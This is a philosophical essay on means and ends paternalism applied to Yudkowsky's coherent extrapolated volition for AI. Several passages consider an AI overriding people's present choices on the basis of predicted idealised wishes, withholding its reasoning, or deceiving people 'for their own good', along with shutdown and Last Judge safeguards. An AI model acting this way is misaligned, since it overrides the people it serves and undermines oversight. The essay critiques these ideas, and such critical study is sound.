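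This is a good defence of leaving people a way out, but it doesn't fully answer Scoccia. It works only if people notice the nuisance and think about whether to put up with it, and many nudges work because people don't. Tom also has to put up with the nuisance whenever he buys cigarettes, though only Ruth benefits. Scoccia therefore seems right that pointing out that people value their health isn't enough to defend a health nudge as means paternalism. The nudge's defenders need evidence of how much people value health relative to the other things they want, and of how many would choose differently if they knew the facts.

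### Selective disclosure

Publishing the facts seems the safest policy, since it lets each person weigh them for herself. Sunstein agrees in simple cases. If people want a refrigerator that works well and costs as little as possible, a government that tells them the running costs isn't questioning their ends.

But officials also have to decide *which* facts to publish. When the American government redesigned its fuel-economy label, one proposal was to give each car a letter grade. The government declined to require the grades, partly because buyers might take them as a verdict on the whole car. Sunstein also worries that, even if nobody misread them, the grades would draw attention to one feature among many, while no government seriously considers grading cars for acceleration, brightness of colour or coolness. He thinks even a plain label has some of this effect, so it involves a small amount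 of ends paternalism.

A car buyer might give equal weight to running costs and acceleration when she thinks about both. But if the window label covers only running costs, she may choose as if they mattered twice as much. The label is accurate and may well have corrected her beliefs about fuel, but it has also changed the weights she uses.

Sunstein imagines a government that has direct access to all of a person's concerns and gives her accurate information about every one of them. He says this government would focus only on means and wouldn't be paternalistic at all. Real governments have to select what to disclose, and to that extent they affect people's ends at least modestly, unless they select a feature that people particularly lack, and need, information about. He says it is "hardly self-evident" that fuel economy is such a feature. There is a fair case that it is, though, since a buyer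 can see a car's colour and feel its acceleration on a test drive, but can't observe five years of fuel bills.

Even the government in the thought experiment would have to put some facts first, and nobody could absorb information about everything she cares about. Sunstein himself says that any disclosure has to be framed somehow, and that the frame can affect people's decisions and even their ends. The thought experiment is more useful as a guide to choosing which facts to tell someone. A helper who can't tell her everything should start with the facts that matter most by her own weights, especially where she is mistaken and the truth would change her choice. Nora's friend would fail this standard if he told her many true and touching things about her father but never mentioned the trains.

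Sunstein warns against being "too fussy or clever" about the distinction between means and ends. When a label concerns something people already care about, such as money, he thinks any intrusion on their ends is modest and perhaps incidental. That seems right for a fuel-economy label, but it would be less convincing for a long campaign that mentioned only one side of a decision.

### Wanting different things at different times

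Disclosure does little for someone who already knows the facts and still wants different things at different times. In Sunstein's example, a person wants to smoke, drink and eat a lot, and later wishes she had done none of it.

Suppose Sam goes out every Friday. On Friday night he values a few more drinks at 10 and weighs the next day's hangover at 6, so he stays. On Saturday morning he weighs the hangover at 15 and wishes he had gone home. He knows exactly how bad it will be, so he has no false probabilities to correct. His values aren't developing either, since the same thing happens every week. If a friend drags him home early, the friend is acting on the weights Sam has on Saturday and overriding the ones he has on Friday.

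In *Paternalism, Manipulation, Freedom, and the Good*, the philosopher Judith Lichtenberg thinks that it rarely helps to talk about what someone *really* wants, as we might when we say that Sam really wants to go home. She says that people hold inconsistent desires. They want a comfortable retirement and also more income now, and a smoker can want a cigarette while wishing that she didn't. Lichtenberg thinks we shouldn't use linguistic tricks to hide the inconsistency. Anyone who designs the conditions under which people choose has to favour some of their desires over others, and she regards this as an unavoidable value judgment.

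Sunstein suggests that in cases like these it may be best to ask what promotes people's aggregate welfare over time, taking all relevant values into account, rather than whether paternalism concerns means or ends. He thinks this welfare is the end people really care about. The proposal gives a sensible answer for Sam. He values the drinks at 10 when he has them and the hangover at −15 when it comes, so he ends up 5 worse off and would do better to go home.

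But this calculation gives Friday and Saturday equal weight, whereas on Friday Sam gives Saturday less. The weight he gives the future relative to the present is part of his ends, just as the weight Tom gives health relative to pleasure is part of Tom's. Sunstein's proposal might justify taking Sam home, but not on the ground that it leaves his ends alone. Sunstein says only that such interventions are "plausibly" justified. He also admits that officials may find it very hard to work out what promotes people's welfare over time, which he takes as a reason to prefer soft paternalism.

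Some of these cases are easier because the person has already decided what he wants. Dworkin describes a smoker who knows the facts and wants to stop but lacks the willpower. He sees no theoretical difficulty in coercing this man, since coercion enables him to carry out his own goal, but he notes that only some smokers want this kind of help. Similarly, if Sam asks his friend on Thursday to take him home at eleven the next night, the friend can appeal to Sam's own plan. Dworkin is less certain about a smoker who knows the facts but discounts the danger because it is far off. He says stopping this man imposes a good on him in one sense and not in another. Sam is in much the same position if he made no request on Thursday.

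### Classifying by person

One can still use the distinction by applying it to a policy's effect on each person rather than to the policy as a whole. An intervention is means paternalism *for a given person* if it leads her to do what she would do with accurate beliefs and her current weights, including those she gives to how she reaches a goal, to risk and to the future. If it leads her to do something else, it is ends paternalism for her, even if it is means paternalism for someone else. For someone like Sam, whose weights depend on when one asks him, there may be no answer unless he has made a plan of his own.

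A policy can therefore be mostly means paternalism or mostly ends paternalism. If 70 smokers in 100 are like Ruth and 30 are like Tom, hiding the cigarettes is means paternalism for most of them. If benefits and harms to different people can be added up, the rule is also worth having, since the Ruths gain 350 in total and the Toms lose 120. But the rule is still ends paternalism for the Toms. Officials would have to justify overriding their ends, and could perhaps do so by pointing to how much the Ruths gain.

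The test can also settle part of the question about Nora. If a month of thinking would only correct her beliefs, for example by making her realise how lonely her father is, then she is like Ruth, and a friend who gets her to visit him is correcting her means. But she might instead come to give her father more weight against her wages. Getting her to visit would then be ends paternalism by the weights she has this morning, though her friend's whole case is that the friend should go by the weights she would have after the month.

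## What extrapolating a person's will changes

Nora's friend hasn't said what her month of thinking would involve, so we can't tell whether he is correcting her means or replacing her ends. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay on CEV is more specific, asking what people would wish if they "knew more", "thought faster", "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". A person can learn a fact without changing her values, but the point of becoming more the person she wishes she were is to change some of them.

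### "Knew more"

Fred asks for box A only because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. As with Nora and the subway, learning one fact would change his choice but not his values, so by the probability-and-value test, someone who hands him box B is correcting his means.

Yudkowsky gives four reasons for thinking that box A wouldn't help Fred. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had taken box B. He originally wanted the box with the diamond in it. He would have asked for box B if he had known one simple fact. All four hold here, which is why hardly anyone would object to giving him box B.

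Extrapolation is messier when a person has a lot to learn. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what computer code Fred would want a friendly AI to have. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer. He would have to face moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, and he would give up many of his people's beliefs. Depending on chance events, he might also design quite different AIs. All of this counts as knowing more, but we should expect such an education to change Fred's values too.

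### "Thought faster"

Yudkowsky gives an example of thinking faster, a phrase he also uses for thinking better. Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would see a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. He would notice an option he had overlooked and see that it would probably work, but his values would stay the same.

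Thinking can change a person's values. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on the discussion forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky imagines people who could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, including moral ones. A man who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time. The talk has changed his values if he wanted the Capulets' suffering for its own sake and now wants it less. If he wanted revenge to deter future attacks, he may instead have learned that it wouldn't work.

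Some things that change people's minds also don't deserve to count as thinking. LessWrong's companion page, *normative extrapolated volition*, gives the extreme example of a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the viewer's brain. It proposes using conditions that people would themselves endorse to separate valid arguments from things that merely change minds. So even this clause needs a standard for good thinking, and people may disagree about it. Yudkowsky now says that terms like "know more" seem complicated and value-laden.

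### "Were more the people we wished we were"

Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that we could look inside Fred's mind, and that we find he simply hates Steve and has made up the justification. But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually realise that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would drop the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. (He would refuse to kill Steve anyway, but he wants to know whether doing so would count as *helping Fred*.)

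Suppose, using invented numbers, that Fred hates Steve enough to value Steve's death at 10, while his moral objection to killing counts for 6 against it. Fred would kill Steve, but not if his hatred shrank until he valued the death at only 2. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so only his values have changed.

Only some of the four reasons for not giving Fred box A still hold. A less hateful Fred would certainly regret the murder. But the actual Fred, who still hates Steve, might not be disappointed at all. He also isn't mistaking Steve's death for something he wants more, as he mistook box A for the box that held the diamond.

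In a milder version of the story, which is closer to the diamond case, Fred is mistaken about his own motive. If someone showed him that he was acting out of hatred, he might call off the murder because of what he already believes about hatred and killing, while still hating Steve as much as ever. Yudkowsky's later account has a similar case, in which someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and thinks she does it out of the goodness of her heart. A printout of her emotions would show her how bitter she is towards people who wear them, and she would change her mind about the campaign, though she could remain just as bitter. In the 2004 essay, however, Yudkowsky also asks what Fred would want if he hated Steve less.

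Fred's regret can't by itself justify extrapolating him with less hatred. One could just as well extrapolate him with more, and the more hateful Fred might be ashamed of his present scruples. Yudkowsky chooses the direction based on Fred's present wish to be a better person, writing that an extrapolation has to start "from the foothills of your current self". This gives him an answer to the charge that he is bringing in foreign values, but it also means that the method works on Fred only because Fred already wants to stop hating.

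Some people may have no such wish. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), the LessWrong user habryka guesses that much of dictators' cruelty is a means of staying in power, so a dictator who no longer had to worry about his position would have little use for it. A commenter replied that plenty of people enjoy dominating others for its own sake, and that a zealot might still want to see sinners in hell after learning that there is no God. Both sides rely mostly on intuition. But if someone is cruel for the sake of it and doesn't wish to be otherwise, making him more the person he wishes he were won't make him kinder.

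In his later account, Yudkowsky replaces this clause with perfect self-knowledge and a better ability to control or modify oneself. He grants that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control which others. The outcome for Fred depends on whether his ideals control his hatred or the reverse, and this depends on which ends count as his own.

### "Had grown up farther together"

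Yudkowsky includes in the extrapolation the effects people have on one another, especially those that make them nicer, because he doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. He also expects that the extrapolation could leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

The company a person keeps changes her beliefs and values at the same time, because friends pass on what they know and what they admire. Nora might come to care more about her wages if she spent her month among colleagues who were proud of supporting their families, and more about her father if she spent it with his neighbours. Whoever picks her company can therefore strongly influence the answer. The clause isn't among the three improvements in Yudkowsky's later account, which are more knowledge, more arguments and more self-knowledge.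 Dropping it makes an extrapolation easier to specify but leaves out one of the ordinary ways people improve.

The rest of the formula concerns how to combine the wishes of different people. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so CEV isn't a simple majority vote. Someone's extrapolated wishes could therefore be outweighed even if they were perfectly clear. That may be unfair to her, but it is a political problem rather than paternalism, because nobody would be overruling her for her own good.

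### Distance, muddle and spread

Yudkowsky has three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted, which he calls ad hoc. *Distance* is how hard an extrapolated wish would be to explain to the person as she is now, and how shaky the steps towards it are. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained the wish. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible, as a medieval farmer would find most of modern physics.

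Fred's wish for box B is a short distance away, and Yudkowsky puts Fred's rejection of the murder at a medium distance. He suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would treat the murder like the box, because we would find an edited Fred's regret as easy to understand as his regret about the diamond. Yudkowsky may be right about distance, but a change in Fred's values wouldn't become a correction of his means just because it was easier to understand.

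We can't tell from the distance of an extrapolation whether it changes a person's means or their ends. If the medieval farmer had a fever, a doctor might have to teach him some microbiology before he saw the sense in taking an antibiotic. That is at least a medium distance, although his end is still to get well. Nora might agree within a minute that she ought to care less about money, which would change her ends over a short distance. A helper who keeps to short distances can still change someone's ends, but that person can at least follow what the helper is doing and refuse.

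*Muddle* is self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. He later imagines a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. These preferences form a cycle, so a helper has no ranking to follow. One option Yudkowsky suggests is to let people like this pick their own toppings and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. If they are vegetarians, he thinks it would be less helpful to give them pepperoni on the grounds that they would enjoy its taste most.

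*Spread* is unpredictability. An extrapolation might show only that someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Suppose Nora could live through her month of thinking 100 times, with small differences in what she read and whom she met, and she chose to visit her father 55 times and to work her shift 45 times. Her friend could then say that she would *probably* choose the visit, but he would be wrong to call it her verdict.

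If an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop and either call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing. He wants it to act only where people's wishes agree. For example, it should protect people from being killed but not interfere with what they put on their pizza.

### How small steps add up

A long extrapolation can go wrong even if each step looks safe. Suppose that it takes ten independent steps to get from Fred's present wishes to those of his idealised self, and that each step has a 90% chance of being one that Fred would accept. The chance that he would accept all ten is

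0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So there is about a 35% chance that Fred would go along with the whole extrapolation. These numbers are illustrative, and Yudkowsky gives none. In practice the steps wouldn't be independent, because someone who has accepted the first few arguments is often more likely to accept the next. If Fred had a 98% chance of agreeing at each step, given that he had agreed to the earlier ones, he would have about an 82% chance of agreeing to all ten.

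A greater worry is that Fred changes along the way. The Fred who judges the tenth step has already gone through nine others. He could accept every step without hesitation, and the Fred who started out could still be appalled by the result. If each step made Nora care 10% more about her father relative to everything else, no single change would seem drastic to her at the time, but after ten steps she would give him about 2.6 times as much relative weight as she did at the start.

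Yudkowsky recognises something like this when he discusses wisdom. One can ask what a person would count as wise if she knew more and thought faster, then ask the resulting wiser person the same question. He says that whoever does this has to keep track of the increasing distance from the original person. But keeping track protects Nora only if someone eventually stops extrapolating because of that distance.

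### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky thinks people should not extrapolate a friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. He notes that society makes dangerous exceptions, such as for parents and children. By this rule, Nora's friend may tell her that the trains aren't running and suggest that she visit her father, but if she still wants to go to work, he should show her the bus stop.

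Yudkowsky would let an AI extrapolate much further, but he makes it easier for distant selves to forbid something than to command it. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but thinks it's probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

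A veto usually leaves people more room than a command, since it rules out only one course of action. But if Nora can only go to her shift or visit her father, forbidding the shift amounts to ordering the visit. Yudkowsky also loosens the rule later in the essay. He no longer builds it into the starting design by default, because he worries that it would make the programmers' mistakes too hard to correct. He says elsewhere that a person's immediate decision counts for something, but that her extrapolated wishes may override it if her future self would predictably shriek in horror.

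The third safeguard limits what CEV is for. Yudkowsky describes CEV as a starting procedure for finding out what arrangement people would want. That might be something quite different from CEV, in which case the procedure would replace itself. If people chose to live under CEV, he would have it set a few simple background rules and provide "emergency first aid", without optimising every detail of individual lives. Such an AI wouldn't put Nora on a bus to her father's house. Even so, a background rule can affect a person more deeply than any single decision. Yudkowsky's example of a present background rule is that people grow old and weak. If an AI changed that rule, it would change everyone's life, including the lives of people who had wanted to grow old.

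To protect against a bad outcome, he would let the programmers switch off a running CEV before a final point of no return, but not steer it towards results they like. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This could prevent a disaster, but one judge's yes isn't the consent of everyone the AI would affect.

### Should an AI follow different rules from a friend?

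Yudkowsky gives two reasons for his rule about friends. People aren't good enough at extrapolating one another's wishes, and they have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". He says that "different precautions apply" to an AI. Presumably a sufficiently advanced AI could predict people much better, and it needn't share their tendency to interfere.

Yudkowsky also gives the example of Fred, whose genie warns him that his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back and obey, so it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred such a genie and shooting him. This is a good argument against building a powerful machine that will carry out any order once it has given a warning. But the genie could have saved Fred just by refusing. Granting a different wish that Fred never made is a much bigger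 step than refusing his, and the example doesn't support it.

Better prediction removes only one of the reasons for leaving people alone. If Cholbi is right, Nora's authority over her life doesn't depend on her being the best judge of it, so she keeps it even if there is a better judge. The point about meddling is also weaker than it looks, since people would still choose how to extrapolate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user because of its moral constraints. If this is coercion at all, the main coercer is whoever set the constraints, not the AI. Yudkowsky accepts part of this when he writes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

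Yudkowsky now describes CEV as a goal only for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and thinks a first advanced AI should carry out limited tasks instead. In a 2023 note, he agrees with the critic Thomas Cederborg that one method of combining people's wishes could let a tiny minority extort everyone else. Under that method, a random person becomes dictator if bargaining fails, so if 1% of people wanted to create a hell for the rest, they could demand almost anything in return for not doing so. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build CEV.

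His reasons therefore justify letting a reliable AI predict further ahead than a friend should, but not letting it act on those predictions with less agreement from the people concerned. If anything, an AI with that much power needs more agreement, because people can't walk away from it as Nora can from a pushy friend.

### Predicting, telling and acting

Predicting Nora's volition isn't paternalism, because it neither influences nor replaces her choice. But it might still wrong her. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works from a complete readout of a person's brain, and Nora might reasonably regard such a readout as an invasion of privacy.

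Telling Nora about the prediction is harder to classify. If someone advises Fred to ask for box B, or opens both boxes and lets him look, he gets accurate information and decides for himself. On Sunstein's account this isn't paternalistic. But Nora can't open a box to check the claim that she would visit her father if she thought about it properly. If the claim came from an AI that had predicted her well before, she might trust it so much that she stopped thinking for herself. If the AI told her to get her to do that, because it doubted that she would choose well by herself, it would be acting paternalistically.

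Most of the paternalism lies in acting on a person's volition. Yudkowsky lists several ways to act on Fred's, including handing him box B, destroying box A with a flamethrower and secretly moving the diamond into box A. They all serve Fred's end, so they are at most means paternalism, but they treat him quite differently. Fred can still object if someone hands him box B and explains why, whereas if someone secretly moves the diamond, he gets what he wanted but believes that he guessed right. Even leaving him alone can be paternalistic in the broad sense. Yudkowsky's last suggestion is to let Fred make his mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully, which is close to what Martha does when she won't help Mary with her maths.

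Whether an action is paternalistic also depends on the reason for it. Someone who stops Fred from killing Steve isn't a paternalist if his aim is to save Steve, even if Fred later thanks him. He would be one if he did it to spare Fred the regret, and he would then be acting on a value that Fred doesn't yet have.

Telling people things usually leaves them freer than acting on their behalf, but Yudkowsky wants CEV to act rather than tell. He guesses that a CEV that argued with humanity, or even showed its reasoning, would hurt us, because we ought to work out our own philosophies. He writes that we need a CEV "that will shut up and help". He does want its background rules to be simple enough for people to understand, and he says that nobody is obliged to agree with what it does. His worry about dependence is also reasonable, since people who could always look up their considered opinions might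 stop forming any. But keeping the reasoning from people for their own good is itself paternalistic, and it leaves them less able to notice when the extrapolation has gone wrong.

Extrapolating a person's will could even lead to deception. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", with no standard of correctness beyond what people would want. An AI built on CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of some well-meant deception. A friend who worked the same way could lie to Nora that her shift had been cancelled, reasoning that she would approve of the lie after a month of reflection.

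## Which ends count as a person's own

Nora's friend and a critic may agree about what she would want after a month of thinking but disagree about whether those wishes already count as hers. If those wishes do count as hers, getting her onto the bus to her father's house serves her ends; otherwise, it replaces her ends with different ones.

Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding which ends belong to a person. We can test them on Fred's two cases, the diamond and the plan to kill Steve, and on a harder third case. Agnes has always been devout. Her brother manages her money, and she has told him to pay a tenth of her income to her church every month. Suppose that if she spent several years reading history, science and theology, she would stop believing in God and wish she had saved the money. Her brother correctly predicts this, so for her own good he starts putting the tenth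 into a savings account.

(The example assumes, purely for the sake of argument, that there is no God. A believer could tell the same story about an atheist who would find faith.)

### Ends people have now

Scoccia, the critic of health nudges, counts only people's current ends as their own, not ends they would have only under hypothetical conditions, such as full information or long reflection. Under his definition, acting on those hypothetical ends is ends paternalism, even if they are predicted accurately.

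By this standard, giving Fred box B corrects his means. Stopping the murder for Fred's own sake is ends paternalism if Fred would call it off only after coming to hate Steve less, because the helper is then acting on weights that Fred doesn't have yet.

Whether Agnes's brother is correcting a means or overriding an end depends on what she wants for its own sake. If she pays the church only because she expects God to reward her, her belief in God works like Fred's belief about box A, and her brother is correcting a means. But if, as seems more typical, she also wants to live faithfully and giving is part of the life she wants, he is overriding one of her ends.

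There is a good reason not to go beyond a person's current ends. Grill's *Respect for what?* reports Scoccia's reasoning that a person's welfare counts equally at every time in her life, whereas respect for her depends on what she prefers now and has preferred in the past. If Agnes lost her faith, she would have a claim to respect as a nonbeliever. But she may never do the reading, in which case nobody will ever hold the views her brother is acting on.

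### Ends that survive the facts

Going strictly by current ends also protects ends that people hold only because of a mistake. A man may want wealth for its own sake because he grew up believing that rich people are happy. He no longer thinks about that belief, but he still wants the wealth.

The public policy scholar Dan Acland (2018), in *The Case for Ends Paternalism*, wants governments to be able to act in cases like this. Le Grand and New accept only paternalism about means, but Acland argues that the principles they use to justify it also justify some paternalism about ends. His central conditions are:

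- There is a body of rigorous social-science evidence about the ends people choose.
- The evidence shows that people choose ends which they themselves would prefer not to pursue.
- They would have this preference if they had adequate information or experience.

Acland adds that other conditions must be met. Presumably one is Le Grand and New's requirement that the government be able to do better than the individual. When the conditions hold, Acland thinks ends paternalism may improve people's wellbeing as they themselves determine it. Le Grand describes this as a justification based on people's misjudgements over ends.

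Acland's proposal partly answers Le Grand and New's claim that no experiment can show that people have the wrong ends. Researchers would only have to show that people who want wealth for its own sake tend to stop wanting it once they know what it is like, not that wealth is a bad thing to want.

This evidence would be hard to get for Fred or Agnes. Losing hatred is different from gaining information, so Acland's conditions cover Fred only if facts or experience would turn him against the murder. Some people lose their faith after years of study and others find it, so it is hard to imagine research that would justify Agnes's brother. Even if some did, Acland would classify what he does as *justified ends paternalism*, not as a correction of means.

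The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires. A person brings the relevant facts to mind, vividly and repeatedly, and sees whether the desire fades. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and considered a desire rational if it would survive it and irrational otherwise. For example, a woman who dislikes all dogs because one bit her as a child might lose the dislike if she often reminded herself how rarely dogs bite. Brandt wanted the test to rely on facts and logic, without anyone telling the person what they ought to want.

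Fred's desire for box A would disappear as soon as he learned where the diamond was. His hatred of Steve might fade if he kept picturing what the murder would involve, or grow if he kept picturing what Steve had done. Agnes's wish to give could outlast her belief in God, just as people brought up with a strict rule can feel guilty about breaking it long after they have stopped accepting it. Brandt's test would then count her wish as rational because it had survived exposure to the facts, although she no longer saw any reason for it. So the test is fairly good at identifying desires that depend on ignorance, but it can also approve desires that survive only because they are hard to lose.

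### The true self and the ideal self

Some paternalists appeal to a version of the person herself, not just to facts she doesn't know. Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* classifies paternalism by the standard a paternalist uses to judge that someone's values are mistaken. Paternalism is *internal* if the standard is what the person herself would judge under suitable conditions, and *external* if the standard comes from elsewhere, such as society's attitudes or the paternalist's own values.

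He gives the example of Mr R., who is paralysed from the neck down after a fall from his horse and can't breathe without a ventilator. A few days later, he asks his doctors to disconnect it, and he is fully capable of making that decision. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern who wants to refuse his request because of what he told his wife is appealing to Mr R.'s own values, whereas a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because most people think the religion is mistaken is appealing to other people's values.

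Ben-Moshe describes two selves that could supply an internal standard. A person's *true self* consists of her deepest and most stable values, and the evidence for it usually lies in her past. Her *ideal self* is what she would be like if she had a fuller imagination or more coherent values, so the evidence usually concerns her future. The idealisation, which he says is very modest, doesn't give everyone the same values.

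So far this is the *constitutive* version of Ben-Moshe's distinction, which concerns whose judgments make up the standard. He uses an *epistemic* version to explain why Mr R. should mind less if his ideal self overrules him than if a stranger does. This version concerns whether the person could come to see the standard as authoritative. Paternalism is epistemically internal if she could do so by deliberating from the values she has now. It is epistemically external if she could never do so, or could do so only after some nonrational change, such as a blow to the head.

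Paternalism can be internal in one sense and external in the other. A doctor might appeal to what a patient's ideal self would want, although no amount of deliberation would bring the patient to accept it. This is internal in the constitutive sense but external in the epistemic sense. Or the doctor might appeal to a moral truth that doesn't depend on anyone's judgments, but which the patient would accept after hearing the arguments. This is external in the constitutive sense but internal in the epistemic sense. The paternalism of the Witness's doctor is external in both senses if the patient could never accept the standard. Ben-Moshe thinks paternalism is easiest to justify when it is internal in both senses.

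The epistemic version limits how long a paternalist can keep insisting that they know what a person really wants. If Mr R. talks about his situation over an extended period and still wants to die, Ben-Moshe thinks his doctors should accept that this may be what he really wants. If they keep claiming to know his real self better than he does, they may be mistaken or bluffing.

Ben-Moshe says that internal paternalism looks like ends paternalism because it questions a person's current values. But it also respects what the person really wants, which is the usual reason for thinking means paternalism milder. He suggests there is a case for replacing the distinction between means and ends with one between internal and external standards. Means paternalism would then be the limiting case of internal paternalism, in which the person's current self is already her true or ideal self. The case of Fred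 and the diamond fits this description because nothing is wrong with Fred's values.

Stopping the murder is internal in both senses if Fred could reason his way out of committing it, starting from his belief that hatred is never a good reason to kill. It would be epistemically external if only a drug could reduce his hatred enough.

Agnes's case is harder. Her brother can appeal to an ideal self who has lost her faith after several years of reading, though that is hardly a modest idealisation. But all the evidence suggests that her *true* self is devout, because she has been devout her whole life. Someone who made her keep up the payments during a brief crisis of faith could also claim to be an internal paternalist. Ben-Moshe accepts that the true self and the ideal self can diverge, and in Agnes's case they support opposite actions. Knowing that an intervention is internal therefore doesn't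 tell us whether it serves ends that are her own.

### The idealised self as an adviser

What an idealised self wants for herself may also be a poor guide to what the actual person needs. A fully informed Agnes would have no use for a history book, since she would already know everything in it, but the actual Agnes might need one. The philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the idealised self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want.

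Railton also required that an account of a person's good not alienate her from it. He thought something can't be good for her if it wouldn't appeal to her at all, even if she were rational and aware of what it involved.

Fred's adviser, who is Fred himself when fully informed, would obviously want him to want box B, and would probably also want him to stop wanting Steve dead. Railton's formula concerns wants about wants, so it gives direct weight to Fred's hope of being free of hatred. It also meets the demand about alienation, because Fred already cares about becoming a better person. But full information wouldn't necessarily make him less hateful. If the informed Fred cared more about revenge than about his ideals, he might want the actual Fred to go ahead.

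Agnes's adviser doesn't believe in God and, if she could keep her own beliefs in Agnes's place, would rather have the savings. But she is advising an Agnes who does believe. She knows how much the actual Agnes's friendships and peace of mind depend on the church, and that Agnes would feel that keeping the savings was stealing from God, so she might well want Agnes to go on giving. Agnes's brother could therefore be right about what Agnes would want after losing her faith and still be wrong about what is good for her now.

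### Respecting several things at once

On each of these standards, one kind of end or desire is decisive. Grill thinks this is a mistake. He holds that we should respect people's choices, their actual preferences and, to a greater degree, what he calls their *true preferences*.

He argues that choices matter even when nothing else is at stake. He imagines picking one of two hummus wraps, although he has no preference between them. A colleague who took it from him and handed him the other would be disrespectful, even though this would frustrate none of his preferences. To show that preferences matter too, he imagines lending a jacket to a guest on a hike. The guest always prefers fashionable jackets to windproof ones, but thinks the decision is his to make. He has some reason to lend her the fashionable one, though she hasn't chosen it and would be more comfortable in the windproof one.

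True preferences, as Grill defines them, are much closer to the actual person than most idealised selves. He objects that full information could give her almost any new preferences, and wouldn't settle which ones to drop when they conflict. He therefore only removes preferences she already has, as few and as weak as possible, until the rest could all be satisfied together in the world as it is. Oedipus prefers Jocasta to any other woman as a wife, but he also prefers any other woman to his mother. Since Jocasta is his mother, one of these preferences must be removed. But a false belief doesn't always disqualify a preference. Someone who wants to stay indoors because of an imaginary storm can have what she wants, so her preference may be a true one.

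Fred can't have both box A and the diamond, and he cares far more about the diamond. Grill would give him box B, though he would see a small moral cost in ignoring Fred's choice. In the case of Steve, Grill's method can't reduce Fred's hatred, since the preferences that remain keep their strength. Using the invented numbers from before, the value of 10 that Fred puts on Steve's death would beat the 6 for his moral objection. Fred's true preference would then be for the murder. (This gives others no permission to help him, of course. Grill's question is only what respect for Fred involves.)

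Grill's own discussion of Jehovah's Witnesses resembles Agnes's case. Many Witnesses want to live forever in a future paradise on Earth. Grill thinks this preference can't be satisfied and so isn't a true one. Without it, he thinks, a Witness's preference against a blood transfusion may be weaker than her preference for recovery. He concludes that doctors have some reason to give the transfusion even against her choice. Ben-Moshe's doctor gives the same transfusion because society rejects the patient's religion, whereas Grill's doctor would at least be weighing things that the patient herself wants.

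Suppose Agnes gives a weight of 8 to pleasing God, 3 to supporting her friends at church and 5 to having savings. Her actual preferences favour the payments by 11 to 5. If there is no God to please, only the other two weights count, and they favour saving by 5 to 3. If she gave her friends a weight of 6, the payments would still come out ahead, by 6 to 5. Either way, Grill would also count her instruction to her brother and her actual preferences, and both favour the church. He says that others typically shouldn't challenge a believer's faith when her choice and preferences are strongly aligned. So Agnes's brother has at most one reason on his side, and it probably isn't strong enough.

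### The verdicts side by side

Railton and Brandt wrote about a person's good and rational desire, so their rows show whether each intervention would serve the person by Railton's or Brandt's standard. The other rows show how each intervention would be classified or judged under the view in that row.

| Standard | Giving Fred box B | Stopping the murder for Fred's sake | Saving Agnes's money |
|---|---|---|---|
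| **Current ends (Scoccia)** | Means paternalism | Ends paternalism if it relies on a less hateful Fred | Ends paternalism if she values a life of faith for itself |
| **Informed ends (Acland)** | Means paternalism | Ends paternalism, justified only if information or experience would change his mind | Ends paternalism, probably unjustified |
| **Desires that survive the facts (Brandt)** | Serves him | Serves him if the hatred would fade | Serves her only if her wish to give would fade |
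| **True or ideal self (Ben-Moshe)** | Limiting case of internal paternalism | Internal if he could reason his way to it | Internal by her ideal self, but against her true self |
| **Ideal adviser (Railton)** | Serves him | Probably serves him | May well harm her |
| **Choices and preferences (Grill)** | Respectful on balance | Depends on how strongly he objects to killing | Probably disrespectful on balance |

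Nobody objects to box B, so the diamond example is a poor argument for extrapolation in general. Several of the standards in the table look beyond what people want now, but none of them clearly supports Agnes's brother. Even if he correctly predicted that Agnes would lose her faith, he would still have to show why her later view should govern her life while she still believes.

### Winning by definition

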